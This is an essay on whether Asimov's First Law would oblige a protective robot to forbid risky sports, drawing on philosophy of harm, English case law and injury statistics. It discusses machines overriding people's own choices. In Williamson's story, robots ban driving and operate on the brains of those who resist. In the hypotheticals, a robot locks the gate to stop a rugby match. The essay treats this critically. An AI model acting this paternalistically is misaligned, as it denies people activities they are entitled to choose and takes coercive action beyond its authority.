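# The First Law of Robotics and the freedom to take risks

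## The First Law and the argument that it forbids sport

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules of conduct that the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave to the robots in his stories. In the fiction, engineers build the Laws into every robot's brain, so that no robot can knowingly break them. In order of rank, they are:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
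2. A robot must carry out the orders that people give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must preserve itself, unless doing so would break either of the Laws above.

Asimov credited the Laws to a conversation with the magazine editor John W. Campbell on 23 December 1940. Campbell said that Asimov already had them in mind and only needed to state them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* traces the First Law to the story "Liar!" (May 1941) and the full set to "Runaround" (March 1942).

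The Laws are strictly ranked. A robot obeys orders only when doing so doesn't conflict with the First Law, and protects itself only when doing so doesn't conflict with either of the higher Laws. An order that would lead to someone's injury therefore has no force. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a two-part study in the engineering magazine *Computer*, concludes that nobody can use such a robot as a tool or accomplice in battery, murder, self-mutilation or suicide. The last two examples show that the order has no force even when the person giving it is the one who would be hurt. If a climber tells a robot to stand aside while she goes up a cliff without a rope, her instruction comes under the Second Law. If the robot's duty to protect her comes under the First, the robot must disregard her instruction.

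The plot of Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround* depends on this ranking. A robot called Speedy is sent to fetch selenium on Mercury, but runs in circles where the pull of the order balances the push of the danger ahead. (Asimov therefore did not always treat the ranking as strict, since an unusually strong Third Law could balance the Second.) Gregory Powell, one of the two engineers on the mission, breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, and the First Law then overrides everything else. Powell chooses that danger freely, and his choice does not weaken the robot's duty to protect him. But he wants to be rescued, and nobody orders Speedy to stay away, so the story is only limited evidence about a climber who wants to be left alone.

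The second half of the First Law, the inaction clause, requires a robot to protect people as well as avoid harming them. Asimov wrote in his autobiography that he included it because of "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem by the Victorian writer Arthur Hugh Clough, which contains the lines "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive". A robot with only the first half of the Law could watch a child drown. The clause forbids this, and it covers every human being, whether or not the robot belongs to them or has charge of them. In Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot", removing the clause has bad results. The clause makes a large difference to sport, because without it a robot would have to refuse to box but could watch other people box.

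The argument about sport uses several terms that can be roughly defined as follows. Harm is damage to a person's body, mind or interests, such as a broken collarbone. Risk is the chance of harm combined with how bad the harm would be. Autonomy is a person's authority to decide matters of their own life by their own judgement. Competence is the ability to understand, weigh and make a particular decision at the time it arises. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, without their agreement, for that person's own good. A protective machine is a robot, vehicle or AI system designed to keep people from harm, including harm from their own acts. Any such machine may act paternalistically, as a robot does when it pulls the climber off her cliff.

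### Williamson's humanoids

Five years after "Runaround", the American writer Jack Williamson took machine protection to its extreme in his novelette "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction. The main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town called Two Rivers. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new shop staffed entirely by sleek black machines called humanoids, whose Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer every household a free trial. By the next day they are serving at the drugstore, unloading trucks and helping the police.

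Underhill, distracted by the collapse of his business, drives through a stop light. A humanoid officer catches up with him and tells him that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings, under the Prime Directive", and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It doesn't threaten him, explaining that its function is not to punish. Earlier that day, when he told another humanoid that he preferred to run his own business and take care of himself, it replied that this was impossible.

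The humanoids go on to forbid anything that might endanger people, including suicide. They operate on the brains of people who resist, who then live contentedly under supervision. Sledge, who invented the humanoids, tries to destroy them and fails. He comes back from the operation without his memories and says he is happy. Underhill goes home and sits with folded hands, because there is nothing left for him to do. On the evening he first met the machines, his ten-year-old son was kicking a football in the street, a game they would probably have stopped. Kirkus Reviews, in a review of *The Humanoids*, a volume that reprints the story with its sequel, describes the outcome as a ban on anything "dangerous, exciting, or new".

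Williamson said in a 1991 interview that the feeling behind the story came from his infancy on a remote Mexican ranch. His mother, terrified of the surroundings, had kept him too long in a crib his father built. He remembered being frustrated that he could not hate his protectors, because he loved them.

Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads the story as a comment on Asimov, in which Williamson looked at Asimov's well-meaning robots from a different angle instead of returning to the old theme of the hostile robot. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* goes further and treats the Prime Directive as a shorter statement of the same basic rules. That is nearly right. "Guard Men from Harm" has the same role as the inaction clause, and a man's wish to take care of himself carries no weight against it. However, the humanoids also pursue human happiness, which the First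 Law does not mention. One of Asimov's robots would also have to consider the ban on injury, in the first half of the First Law, before cutting into a healthy brain. The humanoids profess a similar limit, telling Underhill that they cannot injure anyone except to prevent greater injury to another, but they evidently do not count the surgery as injury. The story therefore shows the First Law applied by machines that put almost no weight on the harm done by their own interference, and it would take a further argument to show that the Law itself leads to the same result.

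### The five premises

The same difficulty arises in more ordinary settings. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* gives the example of a care robot whose elderly user wants to take a steep walk. Falling is a common hazard after sixty-five, and a person can rationally prefer the after-effects of a fall to a life under heavy monitoring, but a robot that allowed the walk would violate the First Law. The computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) had raised the problem earlier in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, which looked for a version of the Law that software could follow. One of the basic questions they listed was "When should an agent prevent a human from harming herself?" They called an agent that does this "vigilant", gave the message asking whether a user really wants to delete all her files as a primitive example,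 and conjectured that people would find vigilance extremely annoying. Their paper only partly answers the question.

Sport is a good test of the question because players take on the risk of injury knowingly and for the sake of the game. The argument that a robot must stop them takes the First Law as given and adds five premises:

1. A sports injury is harm, even if the player accepted the risk of it.
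2. A risk of harm is enough to trigger the First Law.
3. Forbidding the sport does less harm than allowing it.
4. A robot that stands by allows harm through inaction.
5. The player's wishes cannot release the robot from its duty.

The conclusion is that the robot must forbid the sport. "Forbid" here covers any act that stops the game, from locking the gate to holding the players back.

Each premise has some support. The wording of the Law supports the first, because it refers to "harm" and makes no exception for people who agreed to it. A torn knee ligament is the same injury whether or not the player signed a form. Someone might object that harm a person freely risked does not wrong them, and that the Law should cover only harm that does. Clarke finds the definition of injury and harm "particularly problematic", even more so when a robot must also consider psychological harm. Psychological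 harm can count against a ban as well as for it, since a player who has trained all year and is then kept from playing suffers too.

A robot that waited until harm was certain would usually act too late, so any workable guardian has to act on probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the thirty players in a rugby match has a one in a hundred chance of injury, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them gets hurt is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. Over a season of twenty such matches it is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, which is above 99 per cent. A robot in charge of the whole league would therefore face a near certainty of injury, even though each player's risk in a match is small. The problem with premise 2 is that it sets no minimum level of risk, so it also covers staircases, which injure people too. Clarke notes that in Asimov's stories a robot often cannot act without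 some risk to a human being, so a useful robot has to judge what level of risk is tolerable.

The argument depends on the claim that forbidding a sport does less harm than allowing it, because the First Law also prohibits a robot from injuring anyone itself. A robot that knocked a player down to save him from a tackle would achieve nothing. The claim can be true of some sports but not others, and is more plausible for bare-knuckle boxing than for bowls.

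Premise 4 applies the inaction clause and depends on a broad sense of "allow". A referee clearly allows a match. In ordinary usage, it is less clear whether a passer-by who could have stopped the match but walked on also allowed it, but the clause makes no exception for passers-by.

The ranking of the Laws only partly supports premise 5. Because the First Law outranks the Second, a robot must protect players even if they order it to leave them alone. But consent is not the same as an order. A patient who agrees to an operation makes permissible what would otherwise be an assault, without ordering the surgeon to operate. A player's agreement might similarly change what the robot's duty is, and the Second Law does not settle whether it does.

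### Why the conclusion follows

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true and its conclusion false. Picture a robot beside a rugby pitch just before kick-off, and grant two facts: people get hurt playing rugby, and this robot is able to stop the match. (Ability matters because, as Clarke reports, Asimov excused a robot from the First Law where it knew that it was powerless to prevent the harm.)

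Since people get hurt, the match carries a risk of injury. Injury is harm even if the players accepted it (premise 1), so the match carries a risk of harm. That risk is enough for the Law to apply before anyone is hurt (premise 2). If the robot stands by, it allows harm through inaction (premise 4), which the Law prohibits. Standing by could be excused only if stopping the match would do as much harm as letting it run, or if the players had waived their protection. But stopping it would do less harm (premise 3), and the players cannot waive their protection (premise 5). The robot's own safety is no excuse, because the Third Law ranks below the First. So the robot must stop the match.

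One step in this reasoning depends on an interpretation. Read literally, the First Law bans both injuring people and allowing them to come to harm, and gives no guidance to a robot that must do one or the other. Asimov's stories generally have the robot choose the lesser harm in such cases, and the argument reads the Law in the same way. The argument also uses only the original three Laws. In 1985 Asimov put a "Zeroth Law" above them, under which a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. A defender of rugby could appeal to it by claiming that humanity as a whole would be worse off without dangerous games. That appeal is weak, because in *Foundation and Earth* (1986) the robot Daneel, who has tried to live by the Zeroth Law, concedes that in practice robots could never decide what injures humanity.

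Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd must therefore reject at least one of the five premises or the First Law itself. The Conversation rejects the First Law, denying that Asimov's Laws are an adequate ethical basis for robots' dealings with people. That is a reasonable verdict on a rule from a magazine story, but the designer of any protective machine still has to decide what the machine should treat as harm, how much risk should make it act, what downsides of interference are acceptable, whether it is at fault for standing by, and who can call it off.

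The robot's behavior depends on which premise its designer rejects. If the designer replaces premise 2 with a threshold of risk, the robot lets people play rugby but stops them from doing anything above the threshold, whatever they say. If the designer rejects premise 5 instead, the robot lets a competent adult climb the deadliest mountain but may still stop a child or someone who is drunk. If the designer drops premise 4 entirely, the robot doesn't intervene for anyone, even a toddler at the edge of a pond, which is the kind of case the inaction clause exists to cover.

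## What counts as harm when a person has agreed to the risk

Premise 1 holds that a sports injury is harm even if the player accepted the risk of it. Whether that is true depends on what "harm" means, which the First Law does not define. Suppose a rugby player, Anna, breaks her collarbone in a fair tackle. She has a bodily injury. The fracture also sets back her interests, because it makes it harder for her to work, sleep and play again. But it is much less clear that anyone has wronged her.

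In *Harm to Self*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) distinguishes a setback to a person's interests from a wrong, which is a violation of the person's rights. Either can occur without the other. A trespasser who crosses a field without damaging it violates the owner's rights but does not set back her interests. In considering what the criminal law may stop people from doing to each other, Feinberg counts as harm only a setback that also wrongs the person who suffers it. This can be called "wrongful harm". Bodily injury is a separate category, since a surgeon's incision injures the body but usually leaves the patient better off.

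| Event | Bodily injury | Setback to interests | Wrongful harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A surgeon removes a diseased appendix, with consent | Yes | No | No |
| A fair tackle breaks a player's collarbone | Yes | Yes | No |
| A climber falls while climbing alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| A thief empties a player's locker | No | Yes | Yes |
| An opponent breaks a player's jaw with a punch, away from the ball | Yes | Yes | Yes |

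Under an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, a person suffers no wrong from an act he consented to, so the fair tackle is not wrongful harm. *Injuria* here means a wrong, not a physical injury. Anna agreed to play a game in which opponents tackle her, and her opponent tackled her as the game allows. He violated none of her rights, so her fracture is a setback but not a wrong. If "harm" in the First Law meant wrongful harm, the robot beside the pitch would have nothing to prevent, and the argument for forbidding rugby would fail at premise 1.

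### Which sense a protector needs

Feinberg uses the narrow sense of "harm" in the harm principle, which allows the law to stop one person from harming another. When he discusses legal paternalism, the principle that the law may protect people from harm they bring on themselves or agree to, he uses "harm" for any setback, whether or not the person consented. He needs both senses to distinguish the two principles. If a dealer sells a customer a drug that damages the lungs, the harm principle allows the law to ban the sale only if the customer's consent isn't genuine, whereas legal paternalism allows a ban either way. A broken collarbone is still a harm in the broader sense, so a designer who writes wrongful harm into the First Law is choosing a rule that makes an exception for consent.

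Counting only wrongful harm is also a poor choice for a robot with a duty to rescue, because many of the worst setbacks wrong nobody. In an earlier paper on harm and self-interest, Feinberg points out that an earthquake or a plague can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense, although no person has invaded anyone's interests. Accidents caused by people can also wrong nobody. *Consent and the Rules of the Game*, an article in the *Journal of Criminal Law*, describes the English case of Wooldridge v Sumner (1963), in which a rider took a corner too fast, lost control of his horse and injured a photographer. The Court of Appeal called this an error of judgment and found no negligence. A robot that prevented only wrongful harm could have failed to stop the horse. It could also leave people under a collapsed house, or let a toddler drown after he slipped into a pond by himself.

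A designer could repair the definition by counting a setback as harm only if the person has not agreed to risk it. The robot would then rescue the toddler and the earthquake victims and still let Anna play. But this definition includes the exception for consent that premise 5 denies, so anyone who relies on it is disputing premise 5.

### The broken neck

Suppose Anna breaks her neck in a scrum and never walks again. Her paralysis is as severe as it would be if a drunk driver had caused it, so a protector who cares about Anna for her own sake seems to have the same reason to prevent both injuries. Feinberg opposes paternalism, but he accepts that personal harm is "no less harmful when self-caused than when caused by others" and lists this as a consideration in paternalism's favor. If the reason for protecting people from each other is to reduce such harm, it is hard to see why that isn't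 also a reason to protect them from themselves.

He replies that a competent adult has authority over her own life, and that this authority takes precedence over reducing harm. He also reports the worry that a consistently paternalistic state would punish risk-takers and could impose a Spartan regime of compulsory exercise. Both points concern what other people may do to prevent the broken neck, and neither makes it less of a harm.

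In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson notes that Feinberg would let a government tax cigarettes partly to discourage smokers from damaging their own health. Arneson asks why self-harm can be a reason for a tax but no reason at all for a criminal ban. Feinberg answers that criminal punishment is so much more coercive than taxation that the two differ in kind. His objection is then to the coercion, and self-harm still counts as harm, which is all that premise 1 requires. A sports injury is a harm, in the plain sense of a setback, even when the player accepted the risk.

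### Worse off than what?

A setback leaves Anna worse off than she would be in some other situation. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) tried to make this comparison precise enough for software to use. They start from what they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account. Under this account, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off without it.

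Richens and colleagues use an example to show why outcomes alone are not enough to measure harm. A disease kills half of the people who go untreated. A mild treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom die. A drastic treatment cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent survive. But half of the people killed by the drastic treatment, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have lived without it, while the mild treatment kills nobody. They therefore assign the drastic treatment an expected harm of 0.1 and the mild one zero.

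Where there is a finite list of possible outcomes, their formula for harm is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here *a* is the agent's action, *x* the circumstances and *y* the actual outcome. The default action *ā* is the baseline, *y\** is an outcome that the default might have produced, and *U* measures how good things are for the person. For each *y\**, the formula multiplies the amount by which she would have been better off (or zero, if she would not have been) by the probability of *y\** given what actually happened, then adds up the results.

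Suppose a robot controls the gate to Anna's rugby pitch. Suppose also that, on a scale from 0 to 100, she values a match without injury at 80, an afternoon at home at 60, and a match in which she breaks her collarbone at 30, and that the chance of a break is one in a hundred.

If the baseline is Anna staying at home, letting her play does harm only when she gets hurt. The harm is then 60 − 30 = 30, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 30 = 0.3. If the baseline is Anna playing, the robot does harm when it locks the gate. In 99 cases out of 100 she loses 80 − 60 = 20, and in the other case she is better off at home, which counts as zero harm. The expected harm of locking the gate is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8.

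| Baseline | Expected harm of letting Anna play | Expected harm of locking the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna at home | 0.3 | 0 |
| Anna playing | 0 | 19.8 |

With either baseline, playing is worth 79.5 to Anna on average and staying at home is worth 60. A robot that maximized her expected welfare could therefore ignore the baseline, but the baseline matters if the robot treats causing harm as worse than failing to benefit. Richens and colleagues model this by subtracting λ times the harm from the person's welfare, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. Their drug-dose illustration uses values of λ up to 100, because medicine demands a high ratio of benefit to harm. If the designer chooses staying at home as the baseline and sets λ to 100, letting Anna play scores 79.5 − 30 = 49.5, which is less than 60, so the robot locks the gate. If the designer chooses playing as the baseline, the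 robot opens the gate whatever the value of λ.

Always using non-intervention as the baseline might protect rugby, but on this formula an agent who takes the default action never causes harm. A robot that stood and watched the toddler drown would have done no harm, and the inaction clause would have no effect. Richens and colleagues notice a related ambiguity in Asimov's Zeroth Law, where allowing humanity to come to harm could mean causing harm by inaction or merely failing to benefit humanity.

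Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare in place of a default action. They have in mind cases such as a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. The doctor took the default action, yet clearly harmed the patient. On their definition an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

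1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default level.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The robot at the pond now does harm if the default for a toddler is to be alive. In Anna's case, both the fracture and the locked gate count as harm if the default is 80, only the fracture does if it is 60, and neither does if it is 30.

What people can reasonably expect is a natural guide to the level. Beckers and colleagues imagine that Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin is worse off than he might have been, but he had no reason to expect the clubs, so Batman hasn't harmed him. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and received a set every season, the verdict would change. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a country where waiters don't expect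 tips. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for the default and consider this flexibility a strength. That is reasonable in a tool for analyzing disputes, but the designer of a robot has to pick a level. (Richens and colleagues also object that the definition sometimes finds harm in harmless actions, and that it is intractable except in simple causal models.)

The kind of harm also depends on which alternatives were available. In another example from the paper, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, and its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. Compared with doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse, so the harm was not "strict" in the paper's terms. Bob believes he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he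 is right, and alerting him counts as an option, the harm was strict. Likewise, a robot designed only to lock or open a gate will look more justified than one that could also have handed out better padding.

Anna's agreement to play is a reason to set a low default for the match, because she can't expect to come through it without a knock. But the default has to depend on how the injury happened. If it were always 30, it would excuse a fracture from a fair tackle, but it would also excuse an opponent who broke her collarbone with a punch.

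### Injury by an opponent

English criminal courts have had to decide which injuries a player's consent covers. Their general rule is less permissive than *volenti*. In Attorney General's Reference No 6 of 1980, which concerned a fist fight both sides had agreed to, the Court of Appeal held that it is not in the public interest for people to cause each other actual bodily harm for no good reason. Most fights are therefore unlawful regardless of consent. The judgment, as published by the legal archive BAILII, expressly exempts "properly conducted games and sports".

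The House of Lords took a similar approach in R v Brown (1993), when it upheld the convictions of men who had taken part in consensual sadomasochistic acts. According to the law report in The Independent, the acts included branding and bloodletting but caused no permanent injury and required no medical attention. Nobody had complained, and the police found out by chance. Lord Templeman listed surgery, tattooing, ear-piercing and violent sports, including boxing, as forms of violence that remained lawful.

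The courts drew this line by judging which activities deserve an exception, not by the amount of damage, since a lawful boxing match may do far more than the acts in Brown did. On Feinberg's account, by contrast, men who genuinely consented were not wronged. *Consent to Harm* (2009), a chapter in *The Ethics of Consent*, may offer some middle ground. It considers whether violations of dignity are harms to which nobody can consent. A robot that copied English law would permit boxing but break up a private fight between willing adults. It could not justify the difference by the First Law, which mentions only harm.

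The leading case on sport is *Regina v Barnes* (2004). An amateur footballer had seriously injured an opponent's leg with a sliding tackle, which he described as hard but fair. Lord Woolf, giving the Court of Appeal's judgment, said that a person generally cannot consent to bodily harm but contact sports are an exception. In those sports, the question is whether what happened went beyond the risk a player could reasonably be expected to have accepted. The court quashed the footballer's conviction.

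This test covers more than play within the rules. The barristers' chambers 5RB explain in their note on the case that a foul isn't automatically a crime, and that the way people actually play the game counts. Anyone who plays football expects some late tackles, so a robot that treated every foul as an assault would stop matches over tackles that the law leaves to the referee. The test also concerns what players in general could be expected to accept, so Anna's private objection to late tackles would not turn one into a crime.

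Violence unconnected with play is different. According to Edge Hill University's page on criminal law and sport, there have been only a handful of prosecutions in English professional football, including those of Eric Cantona for attacking a supporter, Lee Bowyer for fighting his own teammate and Chris Kamara for violence against an opponent away from the ball. After Barnes, lawyers thought it unlikely that a court would treat a tackle for the ball as criminal. Pendlebury's *The Regulation of on-the-ball Offences* describes how the imprisonment of an amateur footballer, Mark Chapman, for a tackle that caused an injury upset this view, and argues that the boundary between lawful and criminal tackles has become harder to find. A robot would face the same difficulty with dangerous tackles, but not with a punch away from the ball. Such a punch is harm in every sense in the table above, and even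 someone who accepts *volenti* without limits could want a robot to prevent it.

The simple counterfactual test sometimes gives the wrong answer about whether an opponent caused harm. A punch might break Anna's jaw a moment before a fair tackle would have broken it anyway. She is no worse off than she would have been without the punch, so the test finds no harm. Beckers and colleagues solve an equivalent puzzle, in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him. They hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. In Anna's case, the same method holds fixed that the tackle did not break her jaw. Her jaw would then have been intact without the punch, so the punch caused the harm.

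### Consent to a risk and consent to an injury

A surgical patient consents to the incision itself, and someone who gets a tattoo consents to the needle. Anna did not consent to a broken collarbone in that way. She wears padding, tries to fall safely, and would refuse to play if she knew she would break a bone.

*Volenti* can still apply, because it requires only that Anna agreed to what her opponent did. She allowed him to tackle her, knowing that tackles sometimes break bones, so he doesn't wrong her if she is unlucky and gets hurt. Feinberg reasons in this way about a man who agrees to a dangerous proposal while drunk and agrees again the next morning, sober and fully informed. The other party does not wrong him even if the worst of the anticipated outcomes occurs. This reasoning covers only anticipated outcomes, and Anna accepted the danger of ordinary tackles, not of a metal plate hidden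 in an opponent's sleeve.

A woman who bets $50 on a fair coin toss and loses never agreed to lose. She can't demand her money back, but she is still $50 poorer. In the same way, Anna has no complaint against the tackler because she consented, but she still has a broken bone.

Anna's consent also covers less than a robot might infer. She accepted the risk of a fracture, but she didn't agree to go without treatment, and if she breaks a bone she will want help. A robot that rightly let the match go ahead would still have to fetch the stretcher. She also made no agreement with the robot, and letting her opponents tackle her doesn't give a protector permission to stand by. She might give that permission if the robot asked, but premise 5 raises the question of whether her answer could release it from the First Law.

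## How to weigh the danger of an activity against the cost of forbidding it

If a sports injury counts as harm even when the player accepted the risk, the robot beside Anna's pitch still needs to know how much risk should make it act (premise 2) and whether forbidding the match would do less harm than allowing it (premise 3).

### Any risk at all

A robot that acted on any risk would have to forbid far more than rugby, including going to the gym and clearing snow. *Chronic Stress, Exercise and Cardiovascular Disease*, a medical review, lists deer hunting, clearing snow, skiing and racket sports among the activities in which acute heart problems are more common. The CDC, the US public health agency, found that people mention general exercise more often than any other activity in connection with sports and recreation injuries, though this presumably reflects how many people exercise rather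 than how dangerous it is.

A robot can't satisfy the First Law just by keeping people indoors. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) ask whether a home robot should stop you from going out into traffic, and point out that you might also come to harm at home. Medication raises the same problem, since a drug may have harmful side effects but withholding it may also be harmful. They conclude that there would be no way to follow the First Law. That is right if the Law demands that nobody ever come to harm, because every option carries some risk. But if the robot may choose the lesser harm, as Asimov's robots generally do, it can follow the Law as long as it can compare the risks of going out with those of staying in.

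### Comparing activities

One unit for such comparisons is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. A rate of one death per 100,000 is therefore ten micromorts.

In 2025, 16 people died in about 3.47 million parachute jumps in the United States, according to the United States Parachute Association's *How Safe is Skydiving?* (2026). *Marathon-associated sudden cardiac death* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.20 sudden cardiac deaths per 100,000 participants in American long-distance races between 2010 and 2023. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts road deaths at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles.

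| Activity (United States) | Death rate | Micromorts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parachuting, 2025 | 0.46 per 100,000 jumps | 4.6 per jump |
| Marathons and half-marathons, 2010–2023 | 0.20 cardiac deaths per 100,000 participants | 2.0 per race |
| Driving, 2025 | 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles | 1.1 per 100 miles |

On these figures, a parachute jump is about as dangerous as driving 420 miles, and a race is about as dangerous as driving 180 miles.

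The comparison is rough. The road rate is per vehicle mile, not per person mile, and the deaths include pedestrians, so it isn't exactly a driver's own risk. The number of parachute jumps is an estimate from a survey of USPA members, while the deaths include all civilian skydivers. The race figure covers only cardiac deaths and combines marathons with half-marathons. (Older American data in *Physiology and Pathophysiology of Marathon Running* give 0.63 deaths per 100,000 for marathons and 0.25 for half-marathons.) No central register of cardiac arrests at races exists, so Emory's researchers had to search media reports and contact race directors, of whom they reached about 70 per cent (Emory Healthcare, 2025).

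Risk also varies widely around the average. In the same American races, the rate of cardiac arrest was 1.12 per 100,000 for men and 0.19 for women. Zhang and colleagues summarize a Japanese study of more than four million marathon runners, in which the rate was 0.9 per 100,000 among runners in their forties and 5.5 among those aged sixty or over. A robot that used the average would understate the risk to Anna's father and probably overstate the risk to Anna.

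Rugby injures people far more often than it kills them, so the injury rate is more useful than the death rate. In 2013, Williams and colleagues pooled studies of men's professional rugby union and found 81 injuries per 1,000 player-hours in matches. Thirty players on the pitch for eighty minutes make 40 player-hours, so that is about three injuries per match. The injury rate is lower among amateurs.

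National figures show the scale of sports injury but not how dangerous each sport is. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) uses a sample of hospital emergency departments, the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), to estimate injuries across the country. For 2024, CPSC's *NEISS Data Highlights* gives these estimates:

| Activity | Estimated emergency-department injuries | Per 100,000 US residents |
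| --- | --- | --- |
| Lacrosse, rugby and miscellaneous ball games | 97,511 | 29.0 |
| Horse riding | 48,521 | 14.4 |
| Martial arts | 34,538 | 10.3 |

The denominator here is everyone in the country, including the great majority who never ride a horse or play rugby. The lower figure for riding may only mean that fewer people ride, and a robot that ranked sports by this table could end up forbidding the popular ones. Emergency departments also miss people who go to another doctor. APTA's *sports and recreation related injuries top 8.6 million annually* (2017), from the American Physical Therapy Association, reports a household survey that tried to count every injury that received medical attention and arrived at the yearly total in the title. (Hospital injury reports also have a use in robotics, where Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks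 for Semantic Safety*, turned them into test questions for the AI models that control robots.)

### Thresholds and repetition

A designer who replaces premise 2 with a threshold of risk will find any particular number hard to defend. Suppose the limit is four micromorts per activity. Going by USPA's yearly figures, the robot would have allowed parachuting in 2021, forbidden it in 2022, allowed it in 2023 and 2024, and forbidden it again in 2025. Yearly deaths over that period ranged from 9 to 20, and much of the variation was probably due to chance.

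The result also depends on what counts as one activity. A robot with a limit of one micromort per trip would forbid a 100-mile drive (1.1 micromorts) but allow two 50-mile drives (0.55 each), although the total risk is the same.

A limit on total risk would treat the two cases alike, but any risk, however small, will cross it if a person takes it often enough. The calculation is the same as for injuries over a rugby season: if each jump carries an independent probability *p* of death, the chance of dying in one of *n* planned jumps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *np* when *np* is small. At 4.6 micromorts per jump, the results are:

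| Planned jumps | Chance of death |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 217,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 21,700 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,170 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 218 |

Under a lifetime limit of one in a thousand, the robot would stop the skydiver at her 218th jump, even though that jump is no more dangerous than her first. She has already survived the other 217, so their risk is no longer a reason to stop her. The same limit would also forbid ordinary driving after a little over nine years, since someone who drives 10,000 miles a year takes on about 110 micromorts a year.

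### Expected loss

Thresholds fail mainly because they ignore what a person gets in return for the risk. They also often ignore how bad the outcome would be. An expected-loss rule takes account of both. For each possible outcome, the robot multiplies its probability by its severity, and then adds up the results:

Expected loss = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *i* and *sᵢ* is its severity. Suppose that severity is the number of days of normal life Anna would lose, and that one match carries the following risks (the numbers are invented):

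| Outcome | Probability | Severity | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muscle strain | 1 in 20 | 10 days | 0.50 days |
| Broken collarbone | 1 in 100 | 60 days | 0.60 days |
| Broken neck | 1 in 100,000 | 15,000 days | 0.15 days |
| Total | | | 1.25 days |

The broken neck is a thousand times less likely than the broken collarbone, but it contributes a quarter as much to the total because it is so severe.

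The robot then has to do the same calculation for a ban. Anna would miss the match, she might hurt herself doing something else that afternoon, and the robot might injure her while holding her back. If all of this is as bad for her as losing two days, a ban is worse than the match and premise 3 is false. If she hardly cares about rugby and a ban is only as bad for her as losing half a day, premise 3 is true. Whether premise 3 is true can therefore differ between teammates in the same match.

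This rule also covers repeated risks. Over a season of twenty matches, Anna's expected loss is 25 days if she plays and 40 days if she is banned, so playing is still the better choice. The same reasoning applies to a robot in charge of a whole league. If there are 600 player-matches, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a broken collarbone, the robot should expect about six fractures and weigh them against the loss of 600 player-matches of rugby. The near certainty of at least one injury adds nothing to the case for a ban.

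The simple multiplication fails when damage accumulates. If repeated blows to the head cause brain disease, the hundredth blow may do more harm than the first, so the robot would have to consider a player's whole career. Severities are also hard to set. A broken finger is much worse for a concert pianist than for most people, so a robot that used one table of severities for everyone would often misjudge the danger.

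### What a ban costs

The pandemic gave some idea of what a ban on sport would do. According to the National Safety Council's *Sports and Recreational Injuries*, injuries from American football, basketball, soccer, hockey and several other sports fell by more than 60 per cent in the United States between March and September 2020, when many people were under orders to stay at home. Some of the injured may have avoided hospitals, but much of the decline was surely real. A robot that considered only sports injuries would count this as a success.

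Other kinds of harm fell less or not at all. Emergency visits for injuries involving consumer products, a much wider category, fell by only 24 per cent. NHTSA reported 9,164 road deaths in the second quarter of 2020, compared with 9,193 a year earlier. Deaths per 100 million miles driven rose from 1.09 to 1.43, which implies that people drove about a quarter less. A robot therefore can't assume that harm falls in proportion to activity, though the pandemic changed too many things at once to show how a ban on sport alone would affect road deaths.

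Inactivity is itself dangerous. The World Health Organization said in 2020 that a more active world population could avert up to five million deaths a year. That estimate concerns physical activity in general, so it applies most clearly to a robot that forbids every activity that might injure someone, including walking. A person whom a robot keeps only from playing rugby can still go for a walk.

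Studies that follow people over many years suggest that those who do sport tend to live longer. In the Copenhagen City Heart Study, Schnohr and colleagues (2018) followed 8,577 people for up to 25 years. Compared with sedentary people, tennis players had a life expectancy 9.7 years longer, badminton players 6.2, footballers 4.7 and joggers 3.2.

Tennis itself probably doesn't add three times as many years as jogging. Tennis players may be richer or have more friends, and people who are already ill tend not to play. The researchers adjusted for several such differences, but they could not assign people to sports at random, and they left open whether the sport itself lengthened their lives.

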